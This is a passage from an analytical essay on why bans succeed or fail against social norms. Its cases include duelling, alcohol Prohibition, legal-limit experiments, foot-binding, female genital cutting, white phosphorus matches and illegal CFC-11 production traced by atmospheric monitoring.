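- Deaths are harder to hide than scratches, so records probably exaggerate how often duels were fatal. Even so, a death rate of 40% seems high, and the true number of deaths may have been much lower.
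- There is no comparable count from before 1626. The totals show that the ban didn't end duelling, but not whether it reduced it.

Acemoglu and Jackson left these figures out of the introduction to the 2017 published paper, though they still discuss duelling.

Their explanation for the failure doesn't depend on the exact totals. The authorities saw few duels themselves, and most of the participants and witnesses who could have reported one came from the class that duelled. An officer who refused a challenge would presumably have lost standing among his fellow officers, which corresponds to what people in the model lose by behaving differently from their partners.

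People at the top of the legal system often shared the norm that supported dueling. British prime ministers fought duels in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, although dueling was illegal there too. In the United States, Vice-President Aaron Burr fatally wounded Alexander Hamilton, a former Treasury Secretary, in a duel. A clerk or constable probably could not have enforced the law against such men.

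Duelling eventually died out, but it isn't clear how much the bans contributed. Long enforcement may have weakened the custom. Or the upper classes may have come to find duels ridiculous, the courts may have offered a better way to answer an insult, or the aristocrats and officers who cared most about honour may have lost their influence over everyone else. Acemoglu and Jackson note that duelling declined in the northeastern United States after the early nineteenth century but remained strong in the South for a long time. This difference suggests local norms mattered a good deal, unless Southern law was also much weaker.

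In France the norm was older than the ban and survived it for centuries. This is good evidence that a severe penalty can fail against a strong norm, but it doesn't show what happens when a ban loses the public support it began with. Alcohol Prohibition is much more useful for understanding that.

### Prohibition and local enforcement

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the trade in alcoholic drinks throughout the United States. It was ratified in January 1919 and took effect a year later. Its enforcement law, the Volstead Act, covered any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol. The ban lasted until December 1933.

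Campaigners spread prohibition gradually before it became national. García-Jimeno (2011), in a draft of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, reports that almost 80% of American counties had some form of prohibition just before the amendment, up from no more than 15% in 1900. Campaigners won the places that disliked alcohol before the places that liked it, so a drinker in a city that had never voted for prohibition went from legal saloons to a national ban in one step. The change was gradual only for the country as a whole, which makes it different from the gradual tightening that Acemoglu and Jackson recommend.

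Many of the earlier bans were also weak in practice. People in dry states could order alcohol from other states until Congress banned the shipments in 1913, and officials hardly enforced that law either. So some of the country had accepted prohibition without having to give up drinking.

Congress provided little money to enforce the national ban on alcohol. It set up a small agency, expecting state and local police to cooperate and most people to comply. The agency was reorganised repeatedly. The government cut the Prohibition Unit sharply in 1925, Congress replaced it with a new bureau in 1927 because of corruption, and the bureau moved from the Treasury to the Justice Department in 1930.

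García-Jimeno calls federal enforcement almost irrelevant. His better evidence for this is how much the results depended on local officials. He also compares the roughly 74 million gallons of liquor that agents seized in 1929–30 with the 3,375 million gallons a year that a single Pennsylvania bootlegger supposedly produced, but the second figure can't be right, because it comes to about 28 gallons for every person in the country.

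A judge in Oklahoma, which was officially dry, said that nobody could become sheriff if voters knew he intended to enforce prohibition. Judges and juries elsewhere tended to be lenient, which is consistent with Kahan's argument. Federal prosecutions under Prohibition rose from just over 100 per million inhabitants in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80% of all federal criminal prosecutions. The courts coped partly by holding "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in exchange for a small fine. The rise in prosecutions therefore partly reflected how trivial the penalty had become.

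In 1923 New York repealed its state law enforcing Prohibition. Governor Al Smith signed the repeal, although dry organisations urged him to veto it and he risked losing dry votes in a future presidential campaign. The Eighteenth Amendment still applied in New York, but the state's police and courts no longer had a state law to enforce. Several other states had done the same by 1928.

Enforcement of Prohibition varied with local opinion even where state law didn't change. Idaho, Oregon and Washington largely came to accept the ban, while enforcement in Louisiana depended almost entirely on federal agents. In much of the South, officials enforced the ban mainly against Black people. Such selective punishment becomes possible when a law covers far more people than officials want to punish.

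### How enforcement changed opinion

New York's repeal came before the crime that people now associate with Prohibition had peaked, too early to be a reaction to it. García-Jimeno attributes the repeal to the state's large urban population, which had never objected to alcohol. Elsewhere, many people who had supported the ban later turned against it.

To explain this change, García-Jimeno built a model in which opinion, enforcement and crime affect one another:

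1. People in each city have moral views about alcohol, which change slowly or not at all, and beliefs about whether banning it causes crime, which can change quickly.
2. They collectively choose how strictly to enforce the ban.
3. Enforcement affects both the supply of alcohol and the number of homicides.
4. People see the homicide rate, revise their beliefs about the ban and choose a new level of enforcement.

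He fitted the model to records from American cities between 1911 and 1936, including homicide figures for up to 93 cities and police spending for around 250. He used religious membership to measure moral views, since Baptists and Methodists generally opposed alcohol and Catholics, Jews and Lutherans were more accepting of it. He also collected the results of alcohol referendums in 2,083 counties to measure opinion.

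García-Jimeno (2016) attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to enforcing Prohibition. For a city with 10 homicides a year per 100,000 people, that would mean 1.5 more. As local authorities learned from the results, they reduced enforcement, and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its pre-ban size.

The estimates from the 2011 draft suggest that opinion moved so far because almost everyone, including opponents of the ban, was at first very optimistic about its effects on crime, even though people disagreed strongly about whether drinking was wrong. When that optimism proved mistaken, even committed supporters had to reconsider. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had strongly favoured Prohibition, came to believe that it had increased drinking, created a vast number of lawbreakers and reduced respect for the law.

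The share of votes against prohibition rose by about 10 percentage points in the South, 20 in the West and Midwest, and 30 in the Northeast. But Rockefeller had decided that the ban did more harm than good, not that drinking was harmless. Public support for a law can therefore disappear while much of the disapproval of the practice remains, and a poll about the law alone will not show whether people still disapprove of the practice.

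In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, better detection protects a ban because it reduces the number of lawbreakers. In García-Jimeno's model of Prohibition, however, stricter enforcement produced more violence, and voters who saw the violence turned against the ban. He calculates that if people had been less optimistic at the start, cities would have enforced Prohibition less, crime would have risen less and opinion would have changed more slowly. Weak enforcement can apparently help a ban stay on the books, as it did for Arizona's abortion law, but it also reduces the ban's practical effect.

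This last result should be treated with some caution, because it comes from simulating a history that didn't happen, and García-Jimeno assumes that people learned about the ban mainly from homicides. They may also have changed their minds because of corruption, or because they expected legal alcohol to bring jobs and tax revenue during the Depression. The mechanism also depends on black-market sellers fighting over profits. A ban on something that few people want to buy illegally wouldn't produce the same violence.

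### Did people drink less?

Most estimates support the claim by Prohibition's defenders that people drank less during it, although the policy is usually described as a failure. Nobody has sales records for an illegal market, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that it fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years.

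*Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, acknowledges that people drank less during Prohibition but calls the decrease insignificant. It cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that alcohol purchases fell by perhaps 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30. It also suggests that the ban may not have caused all of the early fall, because consumption had been declining since 1910 and reached its lowest point during the depression of 1921, when people had less money to spend.

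The ban's effect is hard to separate from these other influences, and the economist Jeffrey Miron has reached different answers. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), he concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. He suggested that demand may not respond much to price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal sellers avoided enough tax and regulation to keep prices down. He found some support for the explanation about prices. But in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003), Dills and Miron estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%, and that earlier state bans had a minimal effect.

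National Prohibition probably reduced drinking, though probably by less than the raw fall in consumption suggests. A 10–20% reduction in a fatal disease is a substantial benefit, even if most people who wanted a drink could get one. Whether that benefit justified the additional homicides is a separate question from whether the ban worked.

The evidence from after repeal is harder to interpret. Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption immediately afterwards was virtually the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and took longer to return to its earlier level. If the law had still been holding consumption down in 1933, legal sales should have raised it quickly. So perhaps the law no longer had much effect by then, and low incomes were keeping consumption down. Or perhaps some people had lost the habit of drinking during Prohibition and didn't take it up again at once, in which case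 the ban continued to affect consumption for a while after repeal.

### Repealing a constitutional ban

Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years, even though its supporters had put it in the Constitution, where it should have been very hard to remove. Repeal needed two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so any 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it.

These requirements prevented an ordinary majority in Congress from repealing the amendment, but they couldn't make anyone enforce it. Ten years before national repeal, New York passed an ordinary state law ending its help with enforcement. City governments could spend less on enforcement, and juries could acquit, without amending the Constitution. Prohibition therefore lost practical force first where opinion was most hostile to it, long before its opponents had enough support to repeal the amendment.

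Prohibition also lacked the public inattention that protects most old laws, because it directly affected anyone who drank and crime kept it in the news. Its opponents were organised too. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment began advertising the policy's ill effects in 1928, and a women's organisation for repeal followed in 1929. Opposing Prohibition hurt Al Smith in the 1928 presidential election but helped Franklin Roosevelt in 1932.

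Congress also chose a procedure that gave supporters of Prohibition fewer chances to block repeal. It sent the new amendment to specially elected state conventions rather than to state legislatures, so legislators who still supported Prohibition after their voters had turned against it couldn't stop the amendment. Candidates for the conventions ran as "wet" or "dry", which made the elections work much like a referendum.

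Repeal ended the national ban but did not make alcohol legal everywhere. Alabama, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma stayed dry under their own laws, although all except Alabama and Kansas allowed beer sales.

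## Can a ban create the norm it needs?

A fading norm would threaten a ban less if the law itself could make people disapprove of the banned practice. People who grew up under the ban would then come to dislike the practice and report it, whatever their parents had thought. Legal theorists call this the expressive function of law, meaning its effect on what people consider acceptable, as distinct from their fear of punishment.

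### How a law might change a norm

A ban on smoking in cafés can make smokers expect more disapproval, even if nobody's opinion of smoking has changed. Before the ban, a customer who dislikes smoke may not know whether other customers mind it. Politicians want to be re-elected, so the ban is some evidence that most voters do. The legal scholar Richard McAdams and the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have proposed versions of this idea.

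A ban also gives people a point to coordinate on. If there is no ban, a smoker and a non-smoker may each hope that the other will back down. A ban leads the non-smoker to expect the smoker to stop and the smoker to expect the non-smoker to insist, so the smoker usually stops without the police getting involved. McAdams has developed this argument too, and the economist Kaushik Basu extends it to officials. A police officer enforces a law partly because he expects judges and other officers to do their part.

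Finally, fines reduce smoking. Once few people smoke in cafés, anyone who does is more conspicuous, and others think worse of him.

These effects should last different lengths of time. A ban is decent evidence of what voters want when it is new but poor evidence fifty years later, because legislatures often leave old laws alone through lack of interest. Coordination could last much longer, perhaps even after repeal, since nobody gains by being the first to change their expectations. The effect of fines should last only as long as enforcement does, unless people form a habit of complying.

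### Judging conduct on either side of a legal limit

It is hard to show that a law changed a norm, because the same scandal or discovery can change both. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) avoids this problem by using laws that set a sharp cutoff on something that varies gradually, such as age. In Britain, a shopkeeper may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month, but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. Alcohol is hardly more harmful to the younger customer, so if people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the likely reason.

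The published version of *Law and Norms* covers 7,000 participants in the UK, the US and China. The working paper (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) describes experiments with about 5,800 of them, including 1,248 people in three British samples. One of these samples consisted of students, and the other two resembled the general population. Participants read short stories and rated how appropriate the conduct was on a four-point scale, which the economists scored from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Each person saw only one version of each story, so nobody compared the legal and illegal versions directly.

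Most participants could win £30 by matching the most common answer. This rewarded them for reporting what they thought other people considered appropriate, not their own opinion.

| Conduct | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex with a younger person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
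| Bringing in undeclared cash | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The ranges cover the different British samples and ways of asking. Neighbouring answers on the scale are about 0.67 apart, so each fall in the top three rows is bigger than the difference between "somewhat appropriate" and "somewhat inappropriate". An age difference of a month or two had almost no effect when both versions of the story were on the same side of the line.

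The driving results are weaker. Among the students, the fall at the speed limit was not statistically significant once Lane and colleagues allowed for the general tendency to rate faster driving as worse, and the fall at the alcohol limit was borderline. Among 248 Chinese students, by contrast, the speed limit had one of the strongest effects, while the alcohol limit had no significant effect.

To check whether participants were reacting to any limit a story mentioned, legal or not, Lane and colleagues added invented limits, such as a 75 mph motorway speed limit proposed in a petition. In seven of ten tests, ratings didn't jump significantly at the invented limit. In two, they jumped by less than at the legal limit, once in the wrong direction. But in one drink-driving test, the jump was about as large as at the legal limit, so the evidence that the law itself affects ratings is weakest for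 drink-driving.

Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, repeated the approach with about 4,000 people. They again found that laws affect norms, with little difference by race or gender.

These are good experiments, but they test something narrower than a ban that has lost public support. The stories made clear that the person knew the limit, whereas many people don't know what the law is. The participants also lived in countries that already had norms against drunk driving or sex with children. A law may be able to show people where to draw the line on conduct they already worry about, yet be unable to make them worry about conduct they consider harmless.

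A small jump is also compatible with a strong norm. In the US, almost all drivers expect people close to them to disapprove of drink-driving, but the norm is presumably against driving drunk rather than against exceeding a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. A law could have helped create that norm without making people see much difference between 0.079% and 0.081%. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses effects away from the legal limit.

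### What lawbreaking reveals about a person

Lane and colleagues attribute the jumps to what people infer about someone's character. A shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a boy just under 18 risks a fine and a criminal record. One who does it anyway probably cares less about others than one who sells to a boy just over 18, although the sales do about the same harm.

In their model, people differ in how much they care about harming others, and observers think better of those who care more. Suppose this concern is evenly spread from 0 to 1. The sale is worth 1.1 to the shopkeeper, the harm is 1, and a shopkeeper without a conviction has a reputation of 0.6 with strangers. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the results.)

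If the sale is legal, shopkeepers with concern below 0.6 make it. Their average concern is 0.30, so observers assume that anyone who makes the sale has that level of concern. Now suppose the sale is illegal, the fine is 0.9 and the state catches 20% of sellers. Only shopkeepers with concern below 0.33 still sell, and their average concern is 0.17. The ban has nearly halved a seller's reputation without changing how much anyone cares about teenage drinking.

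But if the state catches only 2% of sellers, the average rises back to 0.29. If it catches nobody, the ban has no effect on the norm in this model, because breaking an unenforced law reveals nothing about the lawbreaker.

The 2,767 participants in a separate experiment thought that someone just over a legal limit was less likely to return extra change to a cashier or keep a promise to a friend. The differences were again larger for the three non-driving laws. Participants also thought that drivers often break the law by accident and that police find driving offences hard to measure, which would make a driving offence a less reliable sign of character. The evidence that police tolerance reduces a law's effect on norms was weaker.

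A general norm of obeying the law might also contribute, but by itself it should produce a similar jump for every law, and the jumps differ.

### Beliefs about others can change before opinions do

On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a national lockdown, a day after saying he wanted people to be able to enjoy parks. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) uses a large international survey from 20 to 30 March to study the announcement's effect. It compares the change in British answers with the change in other countries over the same days.

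The belief that other people wanted a general curfew rose by 14 points more in Britain than elsewhere. The difference was 13 points for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings, and only 3 for not shaking hands. Comparing just 22 March and 24 March gave similar results, so the change happened within about two days.

People's own views barely changed. Before the announcement, Britons had underestimated how many others supported strict measures. Afterwards their estimates were more accurate, except on handshakes, where they had been about right from the start. Galbiati and colleagues conclude that the lockdown mostly informed people about a norm that already existed. But it's hard to separate the effect of the legal rule from that of the prime minister's speech. A grave televised appeal without any new law might have had some of the same effect.

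British enforcement was light. Police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, while France issued more than a million. This doesn't fit well with the model in which a law affects norms through the risk of punishment, but both explanations could still be right at different stages of a law. People learn from a new ban what others think, even if nobody enforces it. Once the ban is old, they learn nothing new from it, so its effect on the norm probably depends more on enforcement.

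Psychologists found a similar pattern when the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage in June 2015. The ruling removed a restriction instead of adding one, but it also changed the law for everyone at once. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. After it, people thought other Americans had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*

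The evidence on personal attitudes is mixed. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes another experiment, which Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling, in which more than 1,600 people read different articles about the case. Those who read that the Court would probably favour same-sex marriage became more supportive themselves, at least straight after reading. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves. Attitudes in those states may already have been changing faster, which would explain why they legalised it. But the state laws may also have had more influence, because a law passed by local politicians is better evidence of what the neighbours think than a ruling from Washington.

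A ban that changes only people's beliefs about what others think may increase compliance without leading many people to report violations, since someone who avoids a practice to protect his reputation may not mind when others do it. The lockdown corrected a mistaken belief in Britain, but an old ban could preserve one if, after public opinion has turned against the ban, people still take it as a sign that most others disapprove of the practice.

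### Customs that families can't abandon alone

Foot-binding in China left women with lifelong disabilities, and Qing emperors banned it in the seventeenth century without much success. It largely disappeared in the early twentieth century. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that families bound their daughters' feet because they expected husbands' families to require it. A family that disliked the custom couldn't stop alone without harming its daughter's chances of marriage.

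Suppose binding costs a family 3, in its daughter's pain and disability, and failing to find her a good husband costs 10. If a share *q* of the families she might marry into would accept unbound feet, leaving them unbound has an expected cost of

10 × (1 − *q*).

This is below 3 only if *q* is above 70%. A ban with an expected fine of 2 doesn't help a family acting alone, since it now loses 5 by binding but still loses 10 by not binding. But the ban lowers the share needed from 70% to 50%. These numbers are again illustrative. A ban that fails by itself can therefore make a campaign easier to win.

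Reformers created societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons gave daughters with unbound feet more potential husbands, so families that usually intermarried could give up footbinding together while the rest of the country continued.

Mackie's critics doubt that marriage was the main reason for footbinding. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that it kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work less valuable. If they are right, many families would have stopped without the pledges. Later Chinese governments also campaigned against footbinding, so it is hard to say how much the pledges achieved.

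Mackie also applied his theory to female genital cutting. Senegal made cutting a crime in 1999, with prison for those who perform it. *Trends in female genital mutilation (FGM) among Senegalese women and their daughters* describes the prevalence of cutting as virtually unchanged for at least two decades. In 2019, 25.2% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it.

That figure is a poor measure of the law's effect. Cutting usually happens at a very young age, so most of these women were probably cut before the 1999 ban. Among girls aged 10 to 14 in 2019, all born after the ban, the figure was 16.1%. This suggests a real decline, though perhaps a smaller one than the gap implies, because mothers have had a reason to hide cutting from interviewers since it became a crime. The comparison also can't separate the law's effect from that of campaigns against the practice.

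*Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa* credits much of Senegal's progress to organisations such as Tostan, whose village education programmes usually end with a public declaration against cutting. Campaigners explain the law, and village chiefs can fine people who join a commitment and then break it. This gives the ban local enforcers, which it would probably lack if the state had simply announced it. The anthropologist Bettina Shell-Duncan and her co-authors, who studied responses to the law in rural Senegal, concluded that a ban can support people who have already given up cutting or want to.

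National law may also cover the wrong group. *The role of older women in contesting norms* explains that female genital cutting follows ethnicity. The paper puts its prevalence at 25% in Senegal, where the largest ethnic group mostly doesn't practise it, and 75% in neighbouring Gambia, where the largest group almost always does. A family worried about marriage has to consider what the families it might marry into expect, and some of those families may live across the border.

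*Forbidden, yet common* (2024) reports a much worse outcome among the Oromo of central Ethiopia, where cutting remained acceptable and continued despite the criminal code. The authorities had prosecuted only a few people. The ban had also made cutting more dangerous, because families did it secretly, sometimes using less experienced cutters, and avoided taking injured girls to a doctor. Medical staff were afraid to treat them.

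### How long does the effect last?

Most of the evidence covers weeks or months, so it can't show that a law sustains a norm for decades. The British lockdown data cover 11 days, and the surveys around the same-sex marriage ruling cover about five months. The experiments with legal limits measure opinion at one moment, under laws that were still in force. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* explains that long-term evidence is scarce because norms usually change slowly, so researchers often have to compare countries and assume that the differences come from their histories.

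Casoria, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *Perceived social norm and behavior quickly adjusted to legal changes*, surveyed the same people in France every week for three months of the pandemic. Behaviour and perceived norms changed as soon as the government introduced distancing rules, and changed again as soon as it removed them. This suggests the rules had not created a norm that could outlast them. However, three months is a short time to form a norm, and people may have relaxed partly because they thought the danger had passed.

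A Swiss example concerns a duty rather than a ban. Turnout fell after four cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, according to a 2007 study by Patricia Funk that Lane and colleagues describe. The fine for not voting had been less than a dollar in most cases, so fear of the penalty can't explain much of the fall. The law had apparently supported the habit of voting with almost no enforcement, though Funk did not measure the norm itself.

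Drink-driving laws may be the best evidence that a ban can have a lasting effect on norms. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* (2024) argues that deterrence helped to create the norm against drink-driving. The author's grandfather, a conscientious English doctor married to a magistrate, sometimes drove after drinking, and recalled doctors and judges staggering to their cars after the opera. This would now shock most people of their class. But campaigns and better knowledge of the risks probably changed attitudes too, and because the police still enforce the law, we don't know whether the norm would survive without enforcement.

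Freitas-Groff's referendum study covers a much longer period and found no evidence that passing a policy increased support for it. This result is an average over many kinds of policy, most of which probably gave people little reason to judge one another's conduct, so it doesn't rule out exceptions like drink-driving laws. Still, it makes passing an unpopular ban in the hope that voters will come to agree with it risky.

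## How far can enforcement capacity replace public support?

A state needs the public's help to enforce a ban mainly because it can't see most violations itself. Prohibition agents couldn't watch every cellar, so they depended on neighbours and local police, who often didn't care. Some industrial techniques are much easier to monitor. If only a handful of factories use one and an inspector can recognise it, the state may be able to enforce a ban that hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of.

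### When a state can enforce a ban by itself

In the earlier example of a tipping point, violators gained 20 but faced an expected fine of only 5 once people stopped reporting each other, so the ban collapsed. A ban can avoid this collapse if the state detects more violations itself or if violators gain less. Four conditions help, and legislators can check each of them before they pass a ban:

- A few firms make nearly all of the product. To check this, count the firms that account for, say, 95% of output, and find out how much it costs to start a new one. The cost matters because a ban on large factories can move production into small ones.
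- Outsiders can recognise the technique. An inspector should be able to identify it from the building, the product or the waste, without a tip from someone inside.
- The technique needs an input that officials can trace. The best kind is a chokepoint that has few legal uses. AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that advanced AI meets part of this condition, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the hardware supply chain.
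- Producers can switch to a substitute. The test is whether it does the job about as well at about the same price.

Suppose inspectors can make 50 visits a year. If 1,000 workshops use the technique, each has a 5% chance of a visit. If 25 factories use it, inspectors can visit every one twice. A substitute helps in a different way. If it cuts the gain from cheating from 20 to 4, an expected fine of 5 is enough to deter everyone, even if nobody ever reports a violation. (These numbers are illustrative.)

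It also matters whether the technology already exists. AI Impacts argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop a known one from spreading, because the designs and skills already exist. Matthijs Maas writes in a Verfassungsblog essay that states have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it needed long development, its payoff was uncertain and it had no profitable uses along the way. White phosphorus matches, CFCs and biological weapons were all in use or under development when governments banned them, so in this respect they are hard cases for a ban.

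### White phosphorus matches

Smithsonian Magazine's *Friction Matches Were a Boon to Those Lighting Fires* dates the invention of the friction match to 1826. Manufacturers soon began to use white phosphorus, which poisoned workers and caused phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed their jawbones. Fischer's history of the disease cites records from Zürich for 1867–1889. Most of the patients were women, their average age was 30, and symptoms began about five years after they started the work. As many as 40% died. Surgeons treated the survivors by removing part or all of the jaw.

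Governments first tried to make the factories safer. Britain required them to report cases of phosphorus necrosis, and in 1898 a court fined Bryant & May, a large London match manufacturer, for not reporting them. *Phosphorus Necrosis in Manufacture of Fireworks*, an American report from the 1920s, notes that factories also had to keep medical and dental registers, but cases continued to appear despite the strict rules, and prohibition then seemed the only solution.

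A complete ban was probably easier to enforce than the safety rules, which required inspectors to know how workers handled phosphorus every day and whether the factory was hiding sick employees. Under a ban, inspectors only had to check whether matches contained white phosphorus. Chemists soon developed a quick test to distinguish it from harmless red phosphorus, so an official could buy a box in a shop and test it.

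Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark did so in 1874. France, Switzerland and the Netherlands followed between 1897 and 1901. In 1906 Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed a treaty at Berne that prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of the matches. At least four of them had already banned the matches at home. The treaty still helped them because it reduced the risk that foreign manufacturers would undercut their own with cheap poisonous matches.

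Other countries joined slowly. The Dutch government's treaty database lists Canada as joining in 1914, Australia in 1919, Belgium in 1922, China in 1923, and Argentina and Chile in 1936. The treaty took effect in each of these countries five years after the country joined, which would have given manufacturers time to convert their factories.

The United States didn't sign. Instead, in 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches heavily enough to end their production. The American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reformers, had investigated the disease and lobbied for the law.

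By then manufacturers had a good substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide, which wasn't poisonous in the same way. According to *Chronology of the global match industry*, Bryant & May bought patent rights to a safe phosphorus in 1900. The company announced the next year that it would stop using white phosphorus, five years before the Berne treaty. In the United States the Diamond Match Company held the patent, so a ban would have given it the whole market. President Taft asked it to give up the patent, and it did in 1911, the year before Congress passed the tax.

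Public sympathy had achieved much less. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that made matches with red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wage. The factory lasted ten years, until Bryant & May bought it. Customers could have ended the use of white phosphorus by buying only safe matches, but too few did.

It's hard to say how much the bans contributed. Bryant & May's decision suggests some manufacturers would have switched anyway once they had a substitute, though campaigners and the threat of a ban may have influenced the company. Later events in the United States are better evidence that the law mattered. The tax applied to matches but not fireworks, and by the 1920s investigators were studying the same disease among fireworks workers.

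### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that were once widely used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Every country eventually agreed under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out, with global production to end by 2010. KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

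Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, and they had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a common ingredient of foam, since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that emissions had risen anyway, so the ban was working less well than those reports suggested.

They worked out emissions from changes in the air. CFC-11 lasts for decades, and natural processes destroy roughly one part in 57.5 of it each year. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,500 gigagrams. (A gigagram is 1,000 tonnes.) About 96 gigagrams should then disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 29, someone must have emitted the other 67:

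emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total = 96 − 29 = 67.

The total of 5,500 is approximate. Montzka and colleagues estimated 67 gigagrams a year for 2014–2016, up from 54 for 2002–2012, an increase of 13 plus or minus 5.

New production was one possible explanation, but the atmosphere might also have been destroying less CFC-11 than usual, old foam might have been leaking faster, or factories might have been making the gas by accident. The team's simulations suggested that changes in the atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase. Old foam and equipment could explain the figures only if their leakage rate had doubled in 15 years, which seemed improbable. Accidental production was likely to be small.

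The measurements also gave some idea of where the gas came from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with extra CFC-11 began after 2012 to also contain extra amounts of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

### How scientists traced the emissions

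Scientists had put most of the early monitoring stations in remote places because they wanted to measure the global average. To find the source, they needed stations closer to industry. Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were in the right place.

According to Dialogue Earth, monitoring stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and scientists then used weather data to simulate how the air had travelled to each station and find the pattern of emissions that best explained the spikes. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* and found that eastern China emitted about 7 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than before, with the increase mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

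China accounted for about 40–60% of the global increase in emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, scientists couldn't say where the rest came from because the monitoring network didn't cover other parts of Asia, Africa or South America.

Air samples can trace CFC-11 emissions to a region but not to a particular factory. A factory that leaked 50 tonnes a year would add about a thousandth to the world's emissions, far too little for distant stations to detect, so people had to find the factories on the ground. EIA (2021), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, describes how the group's investigators exposed large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry. The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say*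 (2023) reports that small factories were probably responsible.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings, but it also agreed to set up its own monitoring network and increase the penalties, according to *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* in HVAC&R News. Emissions then fell quickly.

| | World (gigagrams a year) | Eastern China (gigagrams a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
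| Peak years | 69 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The peak years for CFC-11 emissions were 2014–2018 globally and 2014–2017 in eastern China. The global figures come from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021), in which Montzka, Dutton and colleagues corrected their earlier estimates for changes in the atmosphere. Global emissions fell by 18 gigagrams, or 26%, from 2018 to 2019 alone. The team estimated that eastern China accounted for 60% of the fall from the peak, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

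### What detection added

Montzka and colleagues think that stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions fell before the pandemic slowed industry, so an economic slump can't explain the change. But the 2018 paper probably wasn't the only cause. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018, perhaps before the paper came out in May 2018.

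The treaty's ban on CFC-11 did not change during these years, so a new prohibition can't explain the fall either. Monitoring gave other governments evidence to put to China, and later a way to check whether China's response had worked. The check mattered because Chinese inspectors found very little illegal production, while Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories had secretly produced 25 to 100 gigagrams a year worldwide. Without air measurements, the inspectors' results would have seemed to show that there had hardly been a problem.

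Detection can come too late to undo all the damage. Most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak for decades. The Montzka team estimated the extra amount stored in foam at 90 to 725 gigagrams. Still, The Boston Globe reports that the illegal production probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by only about a year. Scientists had feared a delay of up to a decade if it continued.

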